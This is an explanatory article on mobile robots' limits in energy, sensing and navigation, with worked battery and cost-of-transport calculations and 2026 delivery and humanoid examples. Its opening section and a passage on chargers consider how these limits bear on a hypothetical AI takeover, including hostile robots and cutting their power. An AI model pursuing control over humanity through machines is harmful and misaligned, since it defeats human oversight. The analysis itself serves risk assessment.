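# Physical limits of mobile robots: energy, sensing and navigation, and what they imply for AI takeover

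## What must work for a robot to move about on its own?

A mobile robot is a machine that moves itself through its surroundings and acts at least partly on its own sensing. It may roll, walk, fly or swim. Robot vacuum cleaners, campus delivery robots and many military drones are examples. The draft robotics vocabulary from ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines a mobile robot more briefly as a robot "able to travel under its own control".

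A mobile robot must carry its own energy, work out where it is from imperfect measurements, and find a way over ground that nobody prepared for it. By contrast, a factory arm that welds car doors stands on a bolted base, draws its power from the mains and works on parts that arrive in the same place every time. It can also easily calculate where its hand is, because sensors measure the joint angles and the lengths of the links never change. For a flat arm with two links of lengths l₁ and l₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, the hand sits at a horizontal distance x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂) from the base. A mobile robot can measure its joints or wheels too, but it has no fixed base to measure from. Its wheel sensors record how far the wheels turned, which doesn't match how far the robot travelled if the wheels slipped.

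The physical limits of robots also matter to people who study the risks of advanced AI. AI software in a data centre can calculate, persuade people and operate anything with a network connection, but it can act on the physical world only through machines or people. If AI systems ever attempted a takeover, meaning lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, much could depend on what the available machines can physically do. Whether weak robots would stop such an attempt is a separate, disputed question.

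### One parcel, from the van to a flat upstairs

Delivery is a useful example because companies are now attempting it. Boston Dynamics' *Bridging the Porch Gap* describes a test in which a driver loads two boxes onto Spot, the company's four-legged robot, which walks to two houses, crouches and sets a box down at each door. By September 2026, the courier firm Evri was testing Iris, a two-legged robot from the Japanese company Refined Robotics, in Barnsley in northern England. Spider's Web's *To ma zastąpić dostawców jedzenia. Boję się o bezpieczeństwo na chodnikach* (2026) reports Evri's claim that Iris carries up to 15 kg at up to 6 km/h, climbs stairs, and gets in and out of the van by itself.

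Suppose the parcel is for a flat on the second floor. To deliver it, the robot repeats a loop of sensing, estimating its position, planning, moving and checking. Engineers often shorten this to the sense-plan-act loop. Something can go wrong at every stage.

A robot's internal sensors measure its joint angles, wheel turns and, through inertial sensors, acceleration and rotation. External sensors, such as cameras and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light), measure its surroundings. At the edge of the van, the robot needs to measure the height of the drop to the road, but low sun can wash out the camera image, and a puddle can look like flat ground.

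Software uses these measurements to estimate the robot's position and the direction it faces. The simplest method, dead reckoning, starts at the van and adds up every movement since, so its errors add up too. If the estimated direction is wrong by one degree, the robot ends up nearly 0.9 m to one side after 50 m, which is enough to miss a garden gate. Matching camera images to a stored map corrects the error if the street still looks like the map. Satellite positioning helps outdoors but mostly fails in a stairwell, where image matching may also fail because the first-floor landing can look exactly like the second.

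Planning turns the estimate into a route, and the route into the robot's next few movements. ISO counts steps, holes and uneven terrain as obstacles, but whether a given step is an obstacle depends on the robot. The planner therefore has to assess traversability, meaning whether this robot can cross this patch of ground, and with how much effort and risk. The robot will stop on an easily passable path if the planner classes a wet branch lying across it as a wall, and it may fall if the planner classes loose gravel as pavement.

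Then the motors have to carry out the plan. The robot's feet can slip on leaves, the parcel can shift its balance, and a motor can overheat on the last flight of stairs. To reach an upstairs flat, the robot must also get through a street door, which is harder than it looks. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson listed fifteen everyday tasks that would stretch the state of the art, and three of them involved opening a door. Three and a half months later, the start-up Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of the fifteen. Understanding AI (2026) reports that its robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them.

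A robot must check the results of its actions, such as whether its foot landed where planned, whether it has reached the right door, and whether it has released one parcel or two. Boston Dynamics plans to put stop sensors on Spot's conveyor so that the robot can serve several doorsteps from a single load. R-dog, a delivery robot from the Californian company Robot.com, slides parcels out of its rear, but New Atlas' *Wheel-legged robot dog dumps packages* points out that the makers do not explain how it picks the right one. A missed check is a bad kind of failure because the robot carries on without detecting the mistake.

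The loop also runs at several speeds at once. Software in a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body plan, on two legs or a wheeled base) rebalances the body hundreds of times a second, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). The route to the flat, though, may need changing only once during the trip.

A long errand is less reliable than any of its steps. If the delivery has 20 steps and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole errand succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Boston Dynamics wants a pilot in which Spot and a driver together deliver 200 packages a day. If the robot carried all of them with that success rate, about 36 deliveries a day would fail. Raising each step to 99.9% would cut the failures to about four. This is only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and a robot that notices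 a mistake can often try again. But it shows why a robot can look competent at each step and still need frequent rescuing.

### Wheels, tracks, legs and rotors

How hard a trip is depends heavily on the robot's body. Most delivery robots use wheels, which are simple and efficient on hard, smooth ground. Ohio State University uses 125 of these robots, and Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that they made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year. On a typical day they make about 1,500, or twelve per robot. But a staircase or a high kerb can stop a wheeled robot, and Fox News' *How companies are turning devices you bought into billboards* notes that even an awkward building entrance may require a person to step in.

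Tracks spread the robot's weight over a larger area, so it sinks less into mud or sand, and long enough tracks can bridge gaps and climb some stairs. But a tracked robot turns by dragging its tracks sideways, and the friction wastes energy.

A legged robot needs only separate footholds, so it can step over obstacles that a wheeled robot would have to roll across. A four-legged robot can keep three feet on the ground while it moves the fourth, so slow walking tolerates small errors fairly well. A two-legged robot takes up less room and suits stairs and doorways built for people, but it has to balance all the time and usually falls if its motors lose power. Both kinds tend to use more energy than wheeled robots on a good road.

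A drone with rotors avoids the ground, but while hovering it must constantly use power to hold up itself and its load. Drones also have trouble with the last few metres of a delivery. Paige Miller, who manages the Spot product at Boston Dynamics, says delivery drones have been unable to reach the porch and have left packages in the middle of the yard.

Several designers now combine wheels and legs. R-dog has four legs with wheels for feet. Iris rolls on smooth floors to save energy and uses its legs for stairs and rough ground, according to Correio do Estado's *Robôs de entrega já são uma realidade e Inglaterra inicia testes*.

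### From the marked floor to the rubble heap

A robot body that works well in one place may be useless in another. Roboticists call an environment structured if someone has arranged or mapped it for the robot, and unstructured if no one has and the ground, objects, light and people can change without warning. Most real environments fall in between.

A warehouse with a marked floor is one of the easier places for a robot to navigate. Automated guided vehicles there follow a set path using markers or outside guidance, which provide much of the position estimate. The goods can also be limited to products the robot has been trained to handle. In May 2026, a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot pick boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot took around 40 seconds per box, though the company said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to retrain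 it for every new product.

Pavements are mostly flat, but robots must share them with the public. In suburbs, Boston Dynamics says, its Spot robot encounters ice, joggers, children on bikes, bins across the path, lawn sprinklers, and porches that are all different. People may also object to the robots or damage them. In Sheffield, a pilot of small six-wheeled delivery robots stopped in August 2026 after five months. The operator said it had reached its planned end. Residents had complained that the robots got in the way of pedestrians, and vandals had damaged some of them, Spider's Web reports.

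A robot's map of a building site goes out of date as work proceeds. A wall may now cross yesterday's corridor, or there may be a trench where the robot drove on Monday. The site at least has drawings and trained people, which rubble lacks. In rubble, any slab may shift under load, dust obscures the view of cameras and lidar, and broken concrete blocks radio and satellite signals, so every stage of the loop gets worse at once.

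People can also add structure to a place gradually. Boston Dynamics expects that a driver may at first control Spot by hand on the way to an address. The system then saves the route, and Spot repeats it alone on later visits. Those later deliveries are autonomous in an ordinary sense, but they depend on a person's earlier work, so they are weak evidence of how Spot would do on a street it had never walked.

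### Who is steering?

ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance. An arrangement between the two is remote help on request, where the robot operates on its own until it gets stuck and asks a person to take over for a while. Evri used this arrangement in an earlier Barnsley trial with wheeled robots, where staff monitored the robots remotely and could take manual control when the robots met obstacles, according to CILT UK's *Evri Trials Autonomous Delivery Robots in Barnsley* (2026). A person and software can also share control from moment to moment, with the person steering and the software overriding them to avoid a collision.

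A thousand teleoperated robots need about a thousand operators at any moment, while a thousand robots that ask for help once an hour may need a few dozen. Teleoperated robots are also less robust because they depend on a radio link, which adds delay and can fail. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) describes how the Chinese maker Unitree showed humanoids copying an operator's whole body in November 2026, with a delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds. At 6 km/h, a robot travels about 17 cm in 100 milliseconds. Losing the link altogether is worse. According to Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026), a humanoid at a Beijing show in August 2026 reportedly lost contact with its controller and thrashed about on the floor while staff struggled to shut it down.

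A video rarely reveals whether a person or a program is controlling the robot, since a good operator and a good program can produce the same motion and the operator can stay out of the shot. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes demonstrations whose operators were hidden behind the stage, and an obstacle race in which four engineers attended one humanoid, two of them steering it. Many makers don't label their videos. In a small count of ten makers' videos, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) found three labeled as autonomous, all from the company Figure. One had a partial label, five had none, and one was not checked. Long footage doesn't settle the question either. When Figure streamed humanoids sorting parcels for eight hours in May 2026, some viewers still suspected hidden operators (SoylentNews, 2026). Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, suggests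 assuming remote operation unless the company or paper explicitly states otherwise, according to the journalist Jeremy Hsu's *A skeptic's guide to evaluating viral humanoid robot videos*.

Even a genuine video of an autonomous robot leaves out the failed attempts, so developers whose robot succeeds 52% of the time can still show a flawless video of every task.

Clips of teleoperated robots still show what the hardware can do. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, apparently with people controlling them. Understanding AI reasonably concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not. For anyone worried about rapid progress in AI, this is less comforting than if the hardware had been the limit, because software can improve without anyone building a new robot.

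### How the limits pull on one another

Engineers can't fix a robot's energy, sensing and navigation problems one at a time, because each fix depends on the others.

A larger battery stores more energy, but its weight also makes the robot use more power to move. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a walking robot weighs 30 kg without its battery, uses 10 watts to move each kilogram of total weight, and uses another 100 watts for sensors and computers. A 5 kg battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram holds 1,000 watt-hours. The robot draws 10 × 35 + 100 = 450 watts and runs for 2.2 hours. Doubling the battery raises the draw to 500 watts, so the robot runs for 4.0 hours instead of 4.4. The extra 5 kg may also reduce the payload, which for a robot like Iris would mean carrying a third fewer parcels. If the designer keeps the small battery and doubles the power for sensing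 and computing instead, the running time falls to 1.8 hours.

Robot designers have long had to trade running time against weight. Around 2009, the roboticist Dennis Hong complained in Scientific American's *Could Battery Advances Mean a Better Robot?* that adding batteries made a robot too heavy, while a lighter robot lasted only ten minutes. Humanoids in late 2026 run for about 90 minutes to five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., which is a large improvement but still shorter than most working shifts.

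Speed ties movement to sensing. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With half a second to react and braking at 2 m/s², a robot at 6 km/h stops in about 1.5 m. At 12 km/h it needs 4.4 m, and at 24 km/h it needs 14.4 m. Its sensors have to pick out a kerb or a child at least that far ahead, and the software has to interpret the data in time. Both usually take more power.

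Moving more slowly is an obvious solution, but the electronics then use more energy per trip because they draw power for longer. At 6 km/h, a one-kilometre trip takes ten minutes, and 100 watts of electronics use about 17 watt-hours. At 2 km/h, the trip takes thirty minutes and they use 50 watt-hours. The designer could move the heavy computing to a data centre, which saves weight and power on board, but the robot then needs a working radio link to climb the stairs.

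## How long can a robot run before it needs power?

A robot's running time depends on how much energy its battery holds and how quickly the robot uses it. In July 2026, critics complained that the U1, a companion humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, wouldn't run for a whole night. The company replied that two to four hours was typical for full-size humanoids, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). A short calculation explains most of that figure and shows which changes would raise it.

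### Specific energy and cost of transport

Specific energy is the energy a battery stores per kilogram, measured in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. Complete lithium-ion packs store very roughly 150 to 250 Wh/kg, so 200 is a reasonable round number. The cells alone store more per kilogram, because the pack's casing, wiring and cooling add weight but store no energy.

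Cost of transport measures how much energy a machine or animal needs to move its own weight over a distance:

C = P/(mgv)

Here P is the power the robot uses in watts, m its mass in kilograms, g the strength of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and v its speed in metres per second. The units cancel, so C can be used to compare a beetle with a lorry. A 35 kg robot that draws 350 watts at 1 m/s has a cost of transport of 350/(35 × 9.81 × 1), or about 1. A robot with a cost of transport of 1 uses as much energy to move one metre forward as it would need, without losses, to lift itself one metre.

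Range on the ground follows from these two quantities. Suppose the battery makes up a share b of the robot's total mass, stores e joules per kilogram, and delivers a fraction η of that as useful energy. The robot then has ηebm joules to spend, and each metre costs it Cmg joules. Dividing one by the other gives

range = ηeb/(Cg)

The robot's mass cancels out, so a small robot and a large one with the same battery share and the same cost of transport travel equally far. Speed also cancels out, but only if C doesn't change with speed, and it usually does.

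For example, a robot with a cost of transport of 1, no losses, and a 200 Wh/kg battery (720,000 joules per kilogram) that makes up 15% of its mass can travel 720,000 × 0.15/9.81 metres, or about 11 km. At 1 m/s the trip takes about three hours, in the middle of UBTECH's range of running times. If the robot can use only 80% of the stored energy, it can travel 8.8 km. When engineers calculate C from the power leaving the battery, as in most of the measurements below, C already includes motor losses, so η should cover only the energy that never leaves the battery in usable form.

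### When does a bigger battery stop helping?

A bigger battery always increases a ground robot's range, even though the robot has to carry it. People sometimes argue that the added weight cancels the benefit, and Dennis Hong's complaint that extra batteries made a robot too heavy was of this kind. Take a robot that weighs 30 kg without its battery and has a cost of transport of 1 however much it carries. With a 5 kg battery it travels 10.5 km, with 10 kg it travels 18 km, and with 30 kg it travels 37 km. Each extra kilogram adds less range than the one before, because the battery's share of the total mass, b, can never exceed 1. A robot that was nothing but battery would travel 73 km, the maximum for 200 Wh/kg at this cost of transport.

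Hovering is different. A drone stays up by pushing air downwards. If its rotors sweep a total area A and move air of density ρ through them at speed w, they produce a thrust of 2ρAw², and the power they need is that thrust multiplied by w. In a hover the thrust equals the weight W, so

P = W^1.5/√(2ρA)

Doubling the weight therefore multiplies the power by 2.8. A walking robot with a constant cost of transport would only need twice as much.

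If a craft has mass m₀ without its battery and the battery has mass m_b, its hovering time is proportional to m_b/(m₀ + m_b)^1.5. Adding a small mass Δ of battery raises the stored energy by a fraction Δ/m_b and the power needed to hover by a fraction 1.5Δ/(m₀ + m_b). These fractions are equal when m_b = 2m₀, so hovering time is longest when the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the craft, and a heavier battery shortens the flight.

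The figures in the table are for a drone that weighs 1 kg without its battery, has four rotors that are each 25 cm across, and turns 60% of its battery power into moving air.

| Battery at 200 Wh/kg | Power in the hover | Hovering time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 136 W | 44 min |
| 1 kg | 209 W | 57 min |
| 2 kg | 384 W | 63 min |
| 4 kg | 825 W | 58 min |

Few designers would accept doubling the battery from 1 kg to 2 kg for about five more minutes of flight. In practice, they choose a battery well below the mass that maximizes flight time, because the drone also needs spare thrust to carry a load and handle wind.

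So the common claim holds for a hovering drone with a very large battery, but it is wrong about how far a rolling or walking robot can travel. It still has some merit for ground robots, because extra weight causes problems that the range formula leaves out. A heavier robot carries less cargo, hits the floor harder when it falls, and needs stronger joints, which add more weight.

### Wheels, feet and hills

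Comparing the energy use of wheels and legs is hard because wheeled and legged robots usually differ in many other ways. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing both on one robot, a 30.7 kg humanoid that can walk on its flat feet or tip them upright and roll on them as wheels. The team sent it back and forth along 8 m of flat indoor floor, ten round trips at each setting, and recorded the battery's voltage and current. The table gives the cost of transport.

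| Commanded speed | Walking | Rolling, knees bent | Rolling, knees straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.72 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.65 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Walking took two to five times as much energy per metre as rolling with straight knees. Since range is inversely proportional to C, the same battery would take the robot two to five times as far on wheels, as long as the floor stayed flat. The robot could also skate, pushing off with its legs while the wheels turned. Skating used more energy per metre than rolling but less than walking, and the robot couldn't keep its balance that way at the lowest speed.

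The jump in the robot's cost of transport at a commanded walking speed of 1 m/s is probably due more to poor control than to the physics of walking. The published power and cost of transport figures imply that the robot averaged only about 0.35 m/s at that setting, so it used the power of a brisk walk to move slowly. The walking figures are rough because Ning and colleagues estimated speed from the robot's inertial sensor alone. The lowest walking figure, 1.0, is the fairest to compare with other walkers.

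A person still uses far less energy to walk. By a textbook figure, someone who weighs 70 kg and walks at 1.3 m/s uses about 300 watts of food energy, which gives a cost of transport of about 0.34. That includes the energy lost in the muscles, which turn only about a quarter of their fuel into mechanical work. At its best, X2-N uses about three times as much energy as a person to move each kilogram one metre, and somewhat more if we count losses at the power station and in the charger.

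Part of this gap comes from the way robots walk, which software can change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid weighing 4.8 kg, to walk within an energy budget. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries movements in simulation and collects a score, and engineers subtract a penalty for energy use. The size of the penalty is hard to choose, because in the team's tests a low one saved no energy and a high one made the robot fall over. They instead set a fixed limit of 60 joules per 24-second walk, or 2.5 watts, and had the software adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the robot was over the limit and lowering it once the robot was under. A separate limit keeps the left and right steps symmetrical.

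On the real robot, at about 0.12 m/s, an older method that plans each step from a physical model needed 9.1 watts of motor power. The gait from ordinary learning needed 3.9 watts, and the gait learned with the energy limit needed 1.7. Their costs of transport were about 1.6, 0.66 and 0.30. With the energy limit, the robot walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, and its body bobbed less, although nobody had programmed these changes. In simulated pushing tests, it stayed upright about as well as the robot with ordinary training. The whole process took about ten hours on a single high-end desktop graphics card.

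That 0.30 isn't comparable with the similar human figure. Huang and colleagues counted only the mechanical work of the motors (torque multiplied by speed of rotation), not the heat in the windings or the power for the electronics. Measured the same way, X2-N's figure for walking is between 0.28 and 0.90. BRUCE also moved at less than half a kilometre per hour on level ground. The team expects stairs to need a looser limit, because the robot has to lift its feet higher.

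A robot climbing a slope of angle α rises sin α metres for every metre it travels, which adds at least sin α to its cost of transport. That is 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0.34 at 20 degrees. If the motors waste half the energy they use for lifting, a 20-degree slope adds 0.68, and the robot with an 11 km range travels only about 6.5 km.

Ounally, Pierre and Laconte (2026), in *Energy Prediction on Sloping Ground for Quadruped Robots*, measured the energy a Unitree B1, a commercial four-legged robot, used on slopes of roughly 5 to 20 degrees, on a ramp and on grass. The energy needed to go uphill rose roughly linearly with the angle. Going downhill took less energy as the slope steepened, but only when the robot walked forwards. Stepping sideways used more energy than walking forwards, and tended to use more still on steeper ground. An electric car can recover some energy going downhill, but the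 B1 lost it through footfalls, the flexing of its frame and heat. A longer path that climbs gently can therefore use less energy than a short steep one, and a robot that picks the shortest route may run out sooner. The paper's simple model fits the measurements only loosely, so it is better suited to comparing routes than to predicting exactly how far the robot can go before its battery runs out.

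### The energy a robot uses while standing still

An electric motor needs current to produce torque, even when it isn't turning. A robot standing with bent knees does almost no mechanical work, but its knee motors must keep pushing against its weight, and the energy they draw turns into heat. Ning and colleagues found that when the robot X2-N stood still, its joints delivered 0.4 watts of mechanical power while the battery supplied 74 watts. That 74 watts also ran the computer, the communication hardware and the motor electronics.

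Walking at a commanded 0.6 m/s took 128 watts, 58% of which the robot would have used just standing still. Rolling slowly with straight knees took 94 watts, and the standing load was nearly 80% of that. This fixed load is also why the energy used per metre of rolling halved as the robot sped up.

With a one-kilowatt-hour battery, X2-N could walk for about eight hours and stand for only thirteen and a half. A robot that spends most of its shift waiting for work therefore still drains its battery.

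Fixed power also limits how much a better gait can save. At a commanded 0.6 m/s, X2-N's joints delivered 35 watts of mechanical power. Halving that would directly save about 18 watts, or 14% of total power. The saving might be larger, since a gentler gait also needs less current to hold the joints, but it would be far below the factor of two one might expect from BRUCE's motor figures.

Computing also uses power, and in a small robot it can use as much as walking. If X2-N ran a larger AI model on board that used another 100 watts, its walking power would rise by nearly 80% and its range would fall by more than 40%.

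Posture is easier to fix. Straightening X2-N's knees while it rolled cut its power use by 10 to 15%, because the frame then carried load that the motors had been supporting. People stand with straight legs for the same reason. Sitting can also save power. In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to scoot around on an office chair with casters, so that the chair could take its weight during long spells at a table. They trained it in simulation, and the learned behaviour worked on the real robot without further training. In simulation, scooting backwards used the least energy and scooting forwards used by far the most.

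### Heat, cold and old batteries

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so a joint that holds twice the load produces four times the heat. This is a better argument against oversized batteries than their effect on range. Doubling the 5 kg battery in the 35 kg robot from earlier raises the robot's weight by 14% and the heat in a knee that carries that weight by about 31%. The robot may then have to stop and let its knees cool before the battery runs out.

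Overheating causes failures. Ning and colleagues repeatedly switched X2-N between wheels and feet. Under its full weight, it changed from wheels to feet successfully in 27 of 30 attempts. They attributed the failures mainly to worn parts and overheated joints, along with operator errors, electronic faults and a battery too weak to supply the ankle motors. A robot with a low battery can thus fall before it stops running, because the voltage drops just when a joint needs the most power. Liquid cooling, which BRUCE uses for its leg motors, reduces overheating but adds parts and weight.

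Computers also overheat. In 2021 the two-legged robot Cassie ran 5 km on one charge in just over 53 minutes, including about six and a half minutes of troubleshooting, partly because of an overheated computer (World Economic Forum, *Cassie the bipedal robot runs a 5k*, 2021). Humanoid half-marathons in Beijing have since tested robots on courses about four times as long.

In the cold, the chemical reactions in a lithium-ion cell slow down and its internal resistance rises. Well below freezing, the cell may deliver only two-thirds to three-quarters of its usual energy. Charging an ordinary cell quickly below 0 °C can also damage it permanently, because metallic lithium builds up on one electrode. The robot can warm its battery first, but heating it uses energy.

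Batteries also wear out. Engineers often treat a battery as worn out once it can hold only 80% of its original charge, which may take from several hundred to a few thousand charge cycles for ordinary lithium-ion cells. This loss compounds with others. Suppose the robot with an 11 km range has a battery worn to 80%, cold weather cuts the battery's output to 75%, and the robot keeps a fifth of what remains in reserve. Its usable range is then 11 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 5.3 km.

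### What the machines of 2026 manage

Published running times vary with the work as much as with the machine, so a single figure means little unless the maker also states the job. An early version of Digit, the two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, had a one-kilowatt-hour battery that lasted three hours on light duty and an hour and a half on heavy duty, according to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*. Its average power use was therefore 333 watts on light duty and 667 watts on heavy duty.

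Galbot's S1 is rated for eight hours, at the top of the current range for humanoids. Gonzales (2026) points out in *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* that this figure comes from laboratory tests at an average of 60% speed. The battery maker CATL uses the S1 to pick and move materials on its production lines, and factory work could use the charge faster. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives five hours at peak performance for the company's Figure 03 humanoid, which has a 2.3 kWh battery. If that is right, the robot uses an average of 460 watts.

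Agility is instead relying on fast charging for Digit 5. Agility Robotics (2026) announced in October that the robot will work for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, or ten minutes of work per minute of charging, compared with two for the current Digit 4. The Digit 5 figures are targets for a product that isn't on sale yet. In August, the company planned to send early units to customers in December 2026 (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). The October announcement puts early access in the first half of 2027.

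Digit 5's run time of ninety minutes is the minimum that Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* sets for warehouse work. In March 2025, the company said the Digit of the time lasted up to four hours. Digit 5 will therefore run for less than half as long on a charge as its predecessor could, but it will work more hours in a day.

Digit 5 works for 90 minutes of each 99-minute cycle of work and charging, which is 91% of the time, or 21.8 hours a day. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con 9 di ricarica* calculates the same figure. Agility promises "more than 20 hours", which allows up to nine more minutes per cycle for walking to the charger, docking and walking back. Digit 4 works two minutes for every minute of charging, so it can work for at most 16 hours a day. Figure 03 works for five hours per charge, and its 2 kW charger takes at least 69 minutes to fill the battery,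 so it can work for at most 19.5 hours a day.

*Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that Digit 5 operates for about 22 hours on a charge and Digit 4 for 16. These figures appear to be hours per day rather than hours per charge, because they match the daily totals produced by operating-to-charging ratios of ten to one and two to one. Read literally, they would overstate Digit 5's endurance about fifteenfold and badly mislead anyone assessing how far it could get from a charger.

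A robot also has to keep some charge in reserve, because a two-legged machine that runs out of power in an aisle will fall over or need carrying out. Agility's announcement does not give the size of Digit 5's reserve, and TecnoAndroid notes that it also omits the battery's capacity and cycle life, the number of charge cycles it will survive. At 20 hours of work a day, Digit 5 would charge more than 13 times daily, or nearly 4,900 times a year. A battery that lasted 1,000 such cycles would wear out in about eleven weeks, so Digit 5 will need the exceptional cycle life that Nyobolt, its British battery supplier, advertises. A larger reserve would reduce wear, since shallow cycles wear most lithium-ion cells less than deep ones do, but the robot would then carry battery capacity it seldom uses.

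Swapping batteries avoids the wait for a recharge. The S1 can replace its own battery, and Boston Dynamics has designed the production version of its Atlas humanoid to do the same, Gonzales reports. If a swap took three minutes every eight hours, the robot would lose less than 1% of the day. Somebody still has to buy spare batteries, but only a few. If a battery ran for eight hours and took two to recharge, one spare could in principle serve four robots that swapped at different times.

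### What would better batteries buy?

Lithium-ion batteries have improved steadily but slowly. The first commercial cells, in 1991, stored about 80 Wh/kg, and good nickel-based cells now store 250 to 300. At that average pace, energy per kilogram doubles about every twenty years. Cells based on iron phosphate store less, around 160 to 200 Wh/kg, but they are cheaper and usually last longer. Some specialist cells with silicon in one electrode exceed 400 Wh/kg, but they tend to be expensive or wear out sooner.

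Robot makers can improve their battery packs faster than battery chemistry improves for a while, because early robots wasted so much space and weight. Figure raised the energy density of its packs by 94% over three generations. Its first robot carried bulky modules in a backpack, and the latest has the battery inside its torso. Some of that gain came from better packaging, and a company can repeat that kind of improvement only so many times. Energy density also often means energy per litre, and a pack that stores twice as much per litre may not store twice as much per kilogram.

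Doubling specific energy at the same battery weight would double the range, from 11 km to 22 km in the example above. UBTECH's two to four hours would become four to eight, about one shift. The designer could instead halve the battery's weight and store the same energy. The 35 kg robot with a 5 kg battery could then carry 2.5 kg more cargo, or travel about 8% farther with no cargo because it would be lighter. A drone gains more from losing weight. With the same change, the drone in the table with a 0.5 kg battery would hover for 58 minutes instead of 44.

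In the range formula, halving C has the same effect as doubling e. Switching X2-N from feet to wheels at least halves C on a smooth floor, without a new battery. A forecast based only on battery chemistry will therefore miss much of the progress in range. It may also miss that makers can use better batteries to shorten charging instead of extending runs. Fast-charging cells usually store less energy per kilogram because their electrodes have to be thinner, so metal foil makes up more of the weight. Agility's choice of fast charging suggests that warehouse customers value a short charge more than a long run.

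### With a charger nearby, and without one

A group of robots can keep a job going indefinitely even though each one stops every 90 minutes. The Robot Report quotes Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, as saying that two of the present Digit robots work while another charges. At that ratio, keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 1.5 robots. At Digit 5's ratio of ten to one, it takes 1.1, and one charger would serve eleven robots with ideal timing. An owner would then need about 110 robots and ten chargers for 100 posts.

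Such chargers have to be powerful. If a Digit 5 used an average of 500 watts, a 90-minute run would use 750 watt-hours. Replacing that energy in nine minutes would require 5 kW, more than an ordinary wall socket can supply. But at 1.5 kW, about what an American household socket can safely provide, recharging would take half an hour, and the robot could still work for three-quarters of the day.

In a building with electricity, a two-hour battery limits how far robots can go from a source of power but does little to limit how much work they can do. Safety assessors can expect short battery life to soon stop hostile or malfunctioning robots only if the robots can't reach a charger or someone has switched it off. People could try to cut the power, and robots might eventually have to maintain the power plants themselves.

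A robot with an 11 km range can go at most 5.5 km from its charger if it has to return, and 4.4 km if it keeps a fifth of its charge in reserve. Work at the far end shortens the distance further. X2-N uses as much energy in an hour of standing, at 74 watts, as in 35 minutes of walking. On rubble or a steep hillside, where walking takes more energy per metre and the route is unknown, a careful operator would turn the robot back much earlier.

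The usual solution is to bring extra energy along. An electric van with a 60 kWh battery could in principle recharge Figure 03's pack about 25 times, and it only has to get within a few kilometres of the work. Petrol holds about 12,000 Wh/kg, so even a small generator that converts only a fifth of that into electricity produces 2,400 Wh/kg, twelve times what a battery stores per kilogram. But the generator is heavy and noisy, and someone or something has to keep it supplied with petrol.

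Solar panels need no deliveries of fuel, but they provide little power. In a moderately sunny place, a one-square-metre panel that converts 20% of the light collects about 800 watt-hours a day. That would run the 35 kg walking robot from the previous section, which draws 450 watts, for less than two hours. The robot would have to switch off almost completely for the rest of the day, because if it drew as much power standing as X2-N does, standing alone would use up the 800 watt-hours in eleven hours.

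## What do a robot's sensors miss?

A robot with plenty of charge may still have to stop because it can't tell what is in front of it. Its sensors turn physical effects, such as light, radio echoes or the bending of a rubber fingertip, into numbers, which software then interprets. A robot can therefore miss an obstacle because no usable signal reached the sensor or because the software misread the signal. Better software can fix a misreading on every robot at once, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor received.

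### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera measures how much light reaches it from each direction. Cameras are cheap and record colour and fine detail, so they are good for telling a dog from a suitcase. But a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Two cameras side by side can supply one, because a nearby object appears in a slightly different place in each image. Its distance is

Z = fB/d

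where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras, and d the object's shift between the two images in pixels. With f = 700 and the cameras 10 cm apart, a half-pixel error in the shift changes the measured distance by about 3 cm for an object 2 m away, and by about 3 m for an object 20 m away.

Cameras need light, and in dim light they need a long exposure, which blurs the image if the robot moves. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also lists glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops on the lens and the loss of contrast in fog. A blank white wall is a problem even in perfect light, because the software can't match points between images. An image of a clean glass door may show only the corridor behind it, and a reflection in a mirror can look like another corridor.

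Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse, which takes 200 billionths of a second to reach an object 30 m away and return. The measured distance is usually right to within a few centimetres, and lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. But very dark surfaces absorb the pulse, and clear glass lets most of it through. A mirror deflects it, so the lidar records either nothing or an object that seems to be behind the mirror. Mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks the light, and pulses from other lidars can produce false readings.

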